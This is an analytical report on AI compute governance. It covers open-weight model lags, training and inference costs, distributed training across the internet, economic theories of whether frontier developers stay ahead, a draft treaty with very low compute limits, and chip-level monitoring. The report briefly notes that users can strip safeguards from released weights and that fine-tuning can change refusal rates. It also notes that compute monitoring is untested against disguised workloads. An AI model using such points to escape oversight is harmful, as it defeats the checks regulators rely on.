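The open-weight models with the shortest lags need far more memory than a gaming card has. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At 0.54 bytes each, the parameters take up about 1.5 terabytes and would need 48 RTX 5090s. At the recent price of $5,000 per card, the cards alone would cost $240,000. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and would need 19 cards. GLM-4.6, an older model in the series that led the cyber tests, takes about 110 gigabytes even with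 most of its parameters compressed to about two bits each, according to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*.

A company or a criminal group can still run these models without owning anything close to a supercomputer. Two servers with eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips each have enough memory for a compressed Kimi K3. Together they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. The US order of 2023 required companies to report a cluster at 10²⁰, which is several thousand times more. Export controls do cover these chips, though, and a cloud company that rents out such servers can check its customers.

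A new ability therefore takes roughly three to ten months to reach anyone who can pay for a few servers, depending on the test, and roughly six to thirteen months to reach the owner of one expensive gaming card. Both delays depend on companies continuing to publish their models' weights. If Chinese and American developers stopped, people could keep the models they already had, but the delay for new abilities would grow no matter how fast gaming cards improved.

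### The falling price of running a model

Running a model of a given ability is quickly getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the price per token fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least 3.3-fold a year, with large differences between tasks. Chip performance per dollar grows 49 percent a year, which would explain only about a twofold drop over those 23 months. The remaining drop of about fivefold must come from smaller models, better software and lower profit margins.

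The price per token somewhat overstates the saving, because newer models often write many more tokens before they answer. AISI avoided this problem by comparing the cost per task. It found that on cyber tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. These are list prices from two companies, so some of the 45-fold difference may reflect what each chooses to charge.

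On a home computer, the cost of each extra task is mostly electricity. Qwen3.8 27B takes up about 15 gigabytes at four bits, and the RTX 5090 can read about 1,800 gigabytes per second, so the card can produce at most about 120 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis reports that the model wrote an average of 110,000 tokens per task in the Intelligence Index. At that speed, a task takes at least 15 minutes and uses about 0.15 kilowatt-hours, which costs a few cents. The card is expensive, but the cost of electricity hardly limits how often its owner can use it.

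### What this means for thresholds

Released models are a bigger problem for compute rules than faster gaming cards are. A developer can comply with every rule while training a model on a large cluster of chips that need an export licence, but once it publishes the weights, the model can run on devices that no hardware rule covers. AISI notes that users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model.

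Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, almost four times the EU's threshold. The model's parameters take up about 220 gigabytes at four bits each, which fits in the combined memory of seven RTX 5090 graphics cards.

Training many of the best open-weight models also took less compute than the EU's threshold. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and its index of ability.

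| Model | Released | Weights | Training FLOP | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Open | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Closed | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

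Kimi K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4 and scored about the same on the index, with roughly one eighty-sixth of the estimated compute. A model can therefore match closed models trained with well over 10²⁵ FLOP while staying below that threshold itself, in which case the EU would have to designate it individually. The compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change this conclusion. If open models do worse on private tests, the index also overstates Kimi's performance.

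Governments could restrict the release of model weights instead of the hardware. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### Adapting a released model

People with little hardware can also change a model that someone else has trained. In January 2025, researchers from Stanford and other institutions further trained Qwen2.5 32B on 1,000 worked examples produced by a Google reasoning model. The result, s1-32B, scored 59.6 percent on GPQA-Diamond in Epoch AI's data, compared with 47 percent for Alibaba's original model.

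This training run took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours. Even at full speed, the chips would have performed less than 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The EU's threshold is hundreds of thousands of times higher. An RTX 5090 is about a fifth as fast as an H100, so judging by speed alone, it could do the same work in a day and a half.

Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or over 500 gigabytes for a model with 33 billion parameters, which is far more than a single gaming card can hold. But a user can keep the original model compressed and train only a small set of added parameters. *QLoRA* (Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) showed that a 24-gigabyte gaming card could adapt a model of that size this way in less than 12 hours. The method can change a model's style, its skill at a particular task or how often it refuses requests. It is much less useful for teaching a model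 large amounts of new knowledge, so most of what an adapted model can do still comes from the original training run.

### Training one model in many places

Training a large model from scratch takes far more computing than one home has, but several groups have pooled machines over the internet. Slow connections are the main obstacle, as they were for clusters of ordinary computers in the 1990s. In normal training, each chip works on different text, and the chips combine their changes to the parameters after every step. This takes a fraction of a second inside a data centre, but over the internet the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting.

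DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, reduces the data that sites must exchange during training by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before they average their changes. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of it to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The sites exchanged changes once every 100 steps and sent each number in 8 bits instead of 32, which together cut the traffic 400-fold.

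The run took 42 days and used up to 112 H100s on three continents. With sites spread around the world, the chips ran at about 36 percent of their peak speed, compared with 43 percent when they exchanged nothing at all. The penalty for distance was therefore only about a sixth. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter and token, the total was

6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP

In March 2026, the project Covenant-72B described a training run that anyone with suitable hardware could join. About 20 participants at a time, each with eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. At 40 percent of peak speed, 160 such chips would need about 38 days to do that much computation.

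| Training run | FLOP | Compared with the EU's 10²⁵ | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 6 × 10²² | 1/170 | 1/8,000 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1/21 | 1/1,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 1/1.7 | 1/86 |

Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had sixteen months earlier. That is almost fivefold growth a year, about the same as for the largest training runs, which suggests that scattered training is keeping pace with the frontier but not catching up. Two projects are weak evidence of a trend, and a single wealthy sponsor could change it.

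Both projects used data-centre chips because training required so much memory. With methods like DiLoCo, each participant has to hold a complete copy of the model and everything needed to train it. At 16 bytes per parameter, that takes 160 gigabytes for INTELLECT-1, the memory of five RTX 5090s, and about 1.15 terabytes for Covenant-72B, the memory of 36. A participant with one card could join only if the model had no more than about 2 billion parameters. Researchers can also split a single copy among many homes, but then the machines have to exchange intermediate results within every training step, so slow connections delay training much more.

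Volunteers have trained small models with more modest equipment. *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (Diskin et al., 2021) describes how 40 volunteers trained a Bengali language model using free cloud accounts and their own computers. The model has about 18 million parameters, several thousand times fewer than Covenant-72B.

Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better. Most of the work is generating many attempts at a problem, which is inference, and different machines can do this without communicating with each other. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way in 2025, starting from an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. A compressed model of that size fits on an RTX 5090, so gaming cards could in principle generate attempts, although a central group of machines still has to update the model. Leading developers are spending a growing share of their compute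 on reinforcement learning, which could make consumer cards more useful for training than their connections suggest. But Prime Intellect trained its next model, the much larger INTELLECT-3, on 512 H200s in one cluster, which suggests that a single site is still more practical for anyone with access to one.

The largest companies also train across several data centres joined by fast private links. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model this way in 2023, using about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by outside estimates. Each site was a large data centre, so this kind of distributed training doesn't bring frontier training closer to consumer hardware.

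Scattered training is still well below the legal thresholds for general-purpose models, but it has already passed the threshold of 10²³ operations that the US order of 2023 set for biological models. Covenant-72B used almost five times that much. No site in either internet project came close to the order's limit for clusters. INTELLECT-1's 112 chips together had a peak speed of about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, roughly 1/900 of that limit. This gap is one reason some researchers now propose much lower limits.

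## Economic models of who gains from cheaper compute

Rules on large hardware are more useful if the largest developers stay ahead as computing gets cheaper, because new dangers then appear first at companies that regulators can find. One theory predicts that these developers will stay ahead, while another predicts that cheap models will nearly catch up.

### The access effect and the performance effect

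Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to keep their lead as costs fall. Smaller developers can then match the abilities of earlier models (the access effect), but the largest developers can also build better models (the performance effect). Their basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and methods, and that developers use only models they trained themselves.

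Suppose three developers spend $100 million, $1 million and $10,000 on each training run. The effective compute a dollar buys (operations adjusted for better methods) grows tenfold every two years, a little slower than the usual estimates for chips and algorithms combined. A dangerous ability, X, requires as much effective compute as $100 million buys in year 0, and a more dangerous one, Y, requires 100 times as much. The table gives each developer's effective compute as a multiple of what X requires.

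| Year | $100 million | $1 million | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (reaches X) | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 100 (reaches Y) | 1 (reaches X) | 0.01 |
| 8 | 10,000 | 100 (reaches Y) | 1 (reaches X) |

The start-up gets X four years after the large developer, which by then has Y. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, sketch the same sequence and call the time before X spreads a "critical period" for preparing defences. Its length depends on the gap in budgets and the speed of progress:

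delay in years = ln(ratio of budgets) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

With a hundredfold gap in budgets, the delay is four years if efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year and two years if it improves tenfold a year.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that large developers will usually be the first to train models with new dangerous abilities, apart from some specialised models that need little compute. But without thorough testing, developers may not notice some of these abilities until after release, when malicious users can find them too.

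Large developers have increased their budgets. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. If the largest budget in the example also grew tenfold every two years, its owner would have 10,000 times the compute needed for X by year 4, instead of 100 times. The start-up would still reach X in year 4. Higher spending by the largest developers therefore widens their lead without slowing the spread of older abilities. Spending can't grow at that pace for long, since the largest run would cost $1 trillion by year 8.

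The other two assumptions fail, with opposite effects. Leading developers now keep many of their methods secret, which slows everyone else down. But some also publish their models' weights, so the owner of a gaming card can run a model about as good as the best from a year earlier instead of waiting many years to train one.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025 to test how much developers' secret methods matter. It used scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and separated the effects of compute, release date and developer. Compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models, but methods mattered much more for small models. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold, with shared and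 private improvements contributing about equally. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as a typical small developer.

These results support the idea that developers gain the lead by spending more, but one of the inputs looks doubtful. Mertens and colleagues estimate that training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between the best early model, Llama 2 70B, and the best late one, GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so GPT-4.5 would have taken about 4 × 10²⁷, eight times the estimate for Grok 4, a later model. If the growth was smaller, compute would explain a smaller share of the progress, though it would probably still be the largest factor.

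### Why cheap models might catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) presents the rival theory. "Meek" models are those that a developer trains or runs on a small, fixed budget. In this theory, the largest developers keep raising their spending, but the extra money buys less and less.

It measures performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better. In experiments with language models, loss *L* falls with effective compute *C* roughly as

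*L* = 1,070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

No model can remove the 1.7, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is avoidable, but halving it takes about 90 times as much compute.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer who always spends $1,000 per run with one who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. Effective compute therefore grows 3.9-fold a year for the small developer and 14-fold for the large one. If $1,000 buys 10²⁰ FLOP at the start, the formula gives these results:

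| Years | Cost of the large run | Avoidable loss, $1,000 model | Avoidable loss, large model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the large developer's compute advantage keeps growing. It shrinks because the large model has almost no avoidable loss left to remove, while the small model still has plenty.

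The largest runs in 2017 cost about $1,000, so year 10 corresponds to 2027. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts current frontier runs at about $500 million, which is fairly close to the $340 million in that row. The spending in the last row is impossible because it roughly equals the world's annual output. This hardly affects the conclusion, because even if the large developer stopped raising its budget after year 10, it would have very little avoidable loss left.

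The theory predicts the direction of change more reliably than its timing. With an older estimate of how loss falls with compute, the gap peaks after roughly ten years instead of three. The formula comes from runs of less than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the ten-year row extends it to an effective compute of about 3 × 10³¹. *AI* (2026), a brief for general readers from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, says low-budget models "could soon match" expensive ones, but in the table the gap at year 10 is still more than 40 percent of its peak.

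Gundlach and colleagues expect the gap to close much faster for someone who only wants to run a model. If running costs fall to a tenth, a user can run a model ten times as large for the same money. Developers usually train a model ten times as large on about ten times as much text, so training it takes about 100 times as much compute. The user keeps gaining until they can afford to run the best model available.

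The evidence so far is mixed. On a public leaderboard, the gap between the best models in a fixed price range and the best models overall narrowed. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared models with a fixed number of parameters, the gap stayed constant or grew, and they call these data inconclusive.

If the theory is right, rules aimed at large developers work for a limited time, which Gundlach and colleagues call a "governance window". During that time, a few organisations can learn to handle powerful models safely before everyone has them, but they can also use this head start to accumulate power. Afterwards, limits on total compute would no longer stop the best models' abilities from spreading.

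### What a small gap in loss means

A small difference in loss doesn't necessarily mean a small difference in what a model can do. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5 percent chance of error:

pieces of text needed ≈ 2.65 ÷ gap in loss

At the largest gap in the table, the observer needs about 13 words or parts of words. After 20 years the observer needs about 220, which is still less than a page. A human reader would need far more, but the models still differ at that point.

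Small differences matter most in long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that completes each step of a task correctly with probability *p* and never fixes a mistake. The number of steps it can complete with a 50 percent chance of success is

*H* = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(*p*)

If errors are independent, a model that gets 99 percent of steps right has a 50 percent chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and one that gets 99.9 percent right has the same chance of completing about 693. Their scores on a test of single steps would differ by less than one percentage point.

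Sinha and colleagues then gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models did the first step almost perfectly. But the best of this group, a model with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 steps without a mistake, and smaller models failed sooner. Models also made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, an effect the formula leaves out. Newer models that reason before answering did not have this problem, and the best of them, GPT-5, managed over 2,100 steps.

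*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the MIT group, addresses this objection. It proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that can't exceed 100 percent. On a measure without a limit, and with reasonably steady growth, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log(log *C*), which is extremely slow. Many useful measures grow faster. For example, ability on the scale that Ho and colleagues fitted to 38 tests rises with log *C*, so the gap between the two developers would widen by the same amount every year.

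The same pair of models can therefore converge on one measure and diverge on another. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that models complete half the time. Fogelson and colleagues assume that this length keeps doubling every seven months at the frontier, and that a developer with a fixed budget since GPT-4's release follows the same path at 55 percent of the speed. By early 2033, the low-budget model would succeed on about 97 percent of one-hour tasks and the frontier model on 99.97 percent. The longest tasks they could do half the time would take a person about 67 hours and 14,000 hours, or seven working years. (Fogelson and colleagues offer the calculation as an illustration, since nobody knows whether the trend will last that long.)

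The measure that matters depends on the use. An engineer who checks a model's work every few hours gains little from a better model once the current one rarely fails between checks, while an engineer who wants to hand over a whole project keeps gaining. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger chess program is no more useful against people, but it still wins against other programs.

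Both theories predict that a fixed dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon, will spread to small developers. Attacking a defended computer network is an open-ended ability, because the attacker has to outdo a defender who may have a better model. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that limiting a rival's computing power can preserve a lasting gap in open-ended abilities, but can only delay the rival in reaching a fixed one.

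### Winner-take-all markets and many copies

Even a tiny lead is valuable when the best performer takes the whole prize. A trading firm that is slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit, and a government may award a contract to whichever model scores highest. Pilz and colleagues add that a company can keep its customers after losing its technical lead, for instance by building its model into office software they already use.

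These advantages help regulators mainly by keeping the industry concentrated. If customers stay with a few companies, officials can still inspect the models that most people use. But a company's hold on its customers doesn't stop someone else from training or downloading a dangerous model.

Developers with more chips have a more direct advantage, because they can run more copies of a model. If a large model needs about 25 chips, a company with 100,000 chips can run 4,000 copies at once. It could use them to search software for weaknesses, while an attacker with a similar model and a few servers could run only one or two copies. Pilz and colleagues expect this to help defenders even when small developers' models are nearly as good, though not necessarily in biology.

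Extra copies can also speed up research. In Tadepalli's economic model, a fixed stock of chips runs copies of the best AI system as researchers, and each gain in efficiency allows more research on the same chips. If the results stay secret, a developer with many chips could use its advantage in running models to develop better ones. The economic model leaves out the chips that researchers need for training and experiments, so it can't show how large this effect would be.

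### Whether efficiency lowers spending

If better algorithms let developers spend less on computing, the large clusters that inspectors can find might become rarer. Many commentators expected this in early 2025, because DeepSeek had trained V3 so cheaply. Others cited the Jevons paradox, the observation that people sometimes use more of a resource when they learn to use it more efficiently.

An essay from Epoch AI predicts higher spending but rejects the Jevons paradox as a general rule. When cars use less fuel, drivers mostly save money, while more efficient use of water has often led to greater consumption. The outcome depends on how readily buyers replace other things with the cheaper product, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the standard model,

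spending on AI ÷ spending on everything else ∝ (relative price of AI)^(1 − σ)

If the price of AI halves and σ is 2, this ratio doubles. If σ is 0.5, it falls by about 30 percent.

The price of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers first rose, from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 percent of the American economy in 2000, then fell to about 0.6 percent as most buyers already had the machines they wanted. In AI, spending on computing has so far risen more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved.

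That rise shows that efficiency doesn't always cut spending, but it doesn't prove that efficiency caused the increase, since investors were also betting on abilities that did not exist yet. The essay expects the rise to continue if AI can replace human workers, because wages make up about 60 percent of the American economy, 100 times the share of computing hardware. If AI turns out to be mainly a better chatbot, the essay expects demand to level off once everyone has one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may sharply reduce investment if revenue disappoints.

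The incentive to build bigger clusters also depends on the kind of efficiency gain. Distillation mostly helps developers who are catching up, so it gives developers little reason to build a bigger cluster. The design changes in DeepSeek-V3 probably also improve the very largest models, which would make large runs more worthwhile.

### The argument from the human brain

The human brain suggests that a machine could learn a great deal with less compute than current laws cover. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods, such as estimating the calculations needed to imitate the brain's cells and using the brain's energy supply to set an upper limit. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸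 seconds, so

10¹⁵ × 9.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

Twenty years comes to about 6 × 10²³ operations. Both totals are below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and California's of 10²⁶. At the speed assumed earlier, 400 RTX 5090 gaming cards could perform 10²⁴ operations in a year. They would have cost $800,000 at the launch price.

The estimate is very uncertain. Carlsmith considers anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, which gives a lifetime total between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate also leaves out memory. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its cells, and storing one byte for each would fill the memory of over 3,000 RTX 5090s.

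The argument also depends on software that nobody has. Carlsmith estimated the speed needed to run a program as capable as a brain, but did not explain how to write or train one. GPT-4 took about 20 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and Grok 4 about 500 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Neither could do everything a person can, so that much compute is clearly not enough with the methods their developers used.

The lifetime figure leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain's structure and its way of learning over hundreds of millions of years. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to use such comparisons to forecast "transformative AI", which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to a summary by Epoch AI, Cotra raised the lifetime figure to about 10²⁸ FLOP, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and gave it a weight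 of only 5 percent. Comparisons with artificial neural networks gave central estimates from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, and repeating all the computation of evolution would take about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

These estimates assume 2020 methods, so better algorithms would lower them. They are too far apart to say when a small cluster could train something like a human mind. Such forecasts also depend on how fast effective compute grows, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a later finding that Cotra had underestimated that growth.

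The brain shows that learning can be very efficient, so no compute threshold can guarantee that models below it are harmless. Within a few years, a breakthrough in training methods could reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model to below every current threshold. Large developers could use the same breakthrough to train even better models, unless human-level ability turned out to be close to a ceiling.

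### Observations that would favour each theory

| What to observe | The largest developers stay ahead | Cheap models catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Length of tasks that models can complete | The gap in task length keeps growing | The gap shrinks |
| Spending on the largest training runs | It keeps rising, and revenue pays for it | It levels off because customers gain little from better models |
| Attack and defence with unequal models | The side with the better model keeps winning | The better model makes little difference |
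| New models trained from scratch on a fixed budget | They fall further behind on difficult, open-ended work | They approach the best models on that work |

Scores on a fixed test can't settle the question, because every model's score eventually approaches 100 percent. The short delay before open-weight models match closed ones is also weak evidence for the meek-models theory, because many open-weight models come from well-funded companies and some were trained on the answers of stronger models. A better test would give several teams the same small budget every year, bar them from using other developers' models, and compare their models with frontier models on long tasks.

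## Proposals for keeping or replacing hardware controls

People who think hardware controls are getting weaker disagree about what to do next. Some want governments to impose much lower limits soon. Others would regulate companies or the release of models, or prepare society for capable AI that anyone can get. Governments have tried very little of this, so the case for each proposal rests on argument rather than experience, and the dates below are only extrapolations from past trends.

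### A treaty with much lower limits

The strictest plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, whose researchers fear that AI far more capable than people would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that could hold back such AI for decades. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and each could veto decisions.

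| What the draft limits | Level | Above that level |
|---|---|---|
| A new training run | 10²² FLOP | Inspectors must approve it |
| A new training run | 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Chips outside monitored sites | The speed of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes of memory | The owner must move them to a monitored site |

The cluster limit backs up the ban on large runs, since 16 H100s at 40 percent of full speed would need five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But they would pass 10²² in 18 days, and at an unmonitored site nobody would notice.

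The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold, a level that Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models as having passed by mid-2025. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model takes, and because better methods will make later models of that size more capable. They compare the ban to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which forced navies to scrap ships they already had.

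Each country would have 120 days to find its larger clusters, move them to declared sites and hand over a register of the chips' locations, serial numbers and connections. It would have to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. For a training run above 10²² FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the code in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an official list.

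The draft also addresses slow updating, which damaged the supercomputer controls. The head of the treaty's technical body could immediately tighten a limit for 30 days, and the change would last longer only if the leading countries agreed. The European Commission, by contrast, needs months to change its threshold.

### Restricting research

Limits on chips do not stop algorithms from improving, so the draft also restricts research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. The largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored would then shrink at the same rate, until ordinary home computers became dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and consider it morally undesirable to try.

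How much time would these restrictions buy? Suppose that a catastrophically dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods (a guess, since nobody knows the figure). One RTX 5090 performs about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations in a year, so it falls short by a factor of 400,000. If card speed grows 1.37-fold a year and the compute needed falls by a factor of *g*, a single card can train the model in one year after

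years = ln(400,000) ÷ ln(1.37 × *g*)

With *g* at 3, this takes about 9 years. Stopping only the improvement in cards would extend it to 12 years, while stopping only research would extend it to 41. Even imperfect research restrictions that cut *g* to 1.5 would extend it to 18. For the danger from a single card, restricting research therefore matters far more than any government action on chip speed.

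The proposed treaty's restrictions on research are also its hardest part to enforce. About half of the 36 training innovations that Barnett traced in 2025 could have been developed on eight H100s, half the size of the largest clusters the treaty would leave unregulated, so inspectors would have to monitor people rather than hardware. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and they suggest interviews and protection for whistleblowers. They call research restrictions "normally a bad idea" but defend them as unavoidable, citing the secrecy around nuclear weapons research. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because governments ran most nuclear weapons research from the start, whereas companies and universities worldwide publish AI methods.

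AI could make the problem worse. Amodei (2026) writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models already produce most of the code at major AI companies. Once models can also do the research, interviews with human researchers will reveal much less.

### Fifteen ways to lose control

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes fifteen ways such a treaty could become unworkable before governments decide they want one. They fall into four groups: governments lose track of hardware, training thresholds stop working, someone builds or releases a dangerous model, or restraint becomes politically impossible. Barnett also helped write the treaty, so the two papers are not independent judgements.

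Barnett also rates how easily governments could reverse each development that would weaken hardware controls. They could recover from a failure of the monitoring equipment, for instance by switching chips off until they could trust the equipment again. Recovering chips that have spread to unknown owners would be difficult. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make people forget a method or prove that every copy of a file is gone. Governments therefore have a better chance of containing cheaper chips than of containing algorithmic progress or a released model.

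The pathways also increase each other's risks. As algorithms improve, a smaller cluster can train a dangerous model, so the same number of untracked chips poses a bigger risk. If training also works across many small sites, each site can stay below the limit. Barnett concludes that compute rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Regulators would then have no cluster to find, and millions of people would own the necessary hardware.

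Nobody can predict when that will happen, so Barnett recommends less burdensome steps that keep a later treaty possible. Governments would look for existing stocks of AI chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated and encourage small buyers to rent chips in the cloud rather than buy them. But a laboratory that rents has to trust a cloud company with its data, and a few large companies would own even more of the world's computing power. Still, renting would let small laboratories do work that a ban would prevent.

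### How low a cluster limit could go

Universities and ordinary firms would come under the treaty from the first day. One of the draft's examples of a covered cluster is three servers in the same building with eight H100s each. Scher and colleagues reason that few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. But their definition of an AI chip includes graphics processors, and it treats chips in the same place as a cluster even if they aren't linked. By TPP, the performance score used in both American chip rules and the draft, 38 RTX 5090s exceed the 16-H100 limit. They would have cost $76,000 at the launch price, and a games studio could have that many on its desks.

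If better algorithms force the limit down threefold a year, it will reach smaller owners quickly. The table assumes that they keep today's hardware.

| Years of progress | Limit in H100s | Limit in RTX 5090s | An owner just above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 38 | A laboratory with three eight-chip servers |
| 1 | 5.3 | 13 | A firm with one eight-chip server |
| 2 | 1.8 | 4 | An enthusiast with five gaming cards |
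| 3 | 0.6 | 1.4 | A gamer with two cards |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | A gamer with one RTX 5080 |

By this reasoning, the 16-chip limit of November 2025 should already have fallen to about five, although Scher and colleagues left some margin for progress. Gaming cards are also getting faster, which shortens the time until one card can reach the falling limit. If card speed grows 1.37-fold a year, the top gaming card will reach it in about two and a half years. That would take less than a year and a half if algorithms improve tenfold a year, and more than eleven years if research stops.

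A limit of about two H100s is probably as low as a government could enforce. Below that, inspectors would have to search for machines in private homes, where an owner could hide one in a cupboard. Each reduction toward that level also multiplies the number of offices and laboratories to inspect.

Barnett suggests limiting memory before lowering the speed limit any further. Each site in a scattered training project usually holds a full copy of the model, so the draft's limit of 1,280 gigabytes allows about 80 billion parameters, just enough for Covenant-72B, the largest of the internet projects described earlier. A limit of 160 gigabytes would allow only 10 billion. Five RTX 5090s would fit within that limit, but two of Apple's largest laptops, with 128 gigabytes each, might not, because their graphics processors share the main memory. A memory limit therefore affects gamers less than a speed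 limit does, but it burdens people who bought high-memory laptops for other reasons.

The rules would also burden people who don't own large machines. Inspectors could examine all the training data for a monitored run, which might include medical records or trade secrets, although the draft restricts copying and allows exceptions for medical technology. Barnett mentions that internet providers could search customers' traffic for signs of scattered training. Academic and volunteer projects would need permission from two governments, and INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B were both well above 10²² FLOP. Countries outside the treaty would get no AI chips. As worded, the 14-day notice covers any transfer of AI chips, which would be even harder on shops than the ten-day notices that kept Apple's G4 out of some markets in 1999.

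Critics also fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would be very useful to an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but consider the alternative worse, because a private company that built superintelligence might leave ten or fewer people in control of it. This argument will not convince readers who think superintelligence is unlikely or far off. They will find the treaty's burdens far too great, while someone who accepts even a 10 percent chance of extinction may find them small. Better estimates of hardware trends won't settle that disagreement. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for a treaty does not exist, and they propose starting with smaller steps such as sharing information.

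### Mechanisms built into new chips

Chips that reported their location or counted their operations would make inspections easier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 such tools and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses and for how long. In one test, software identified AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has tested it systematically against customers who try to disguise their work.

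One design for counting operations works like a prepaid meter. Small security circuits on the chip hold an allowance that falls with every calculation, and the chip stops when the allowance runs out unless its owner gets a new licence. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about half a percent of an Nvidia H100. Another design puts one supervising processor in a sealed case with the AI chip. This design is easier to protect but might slow everything that passes through the processor. The H100 already counts its operations, but Nvidia built the counters to find faults, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's control software.

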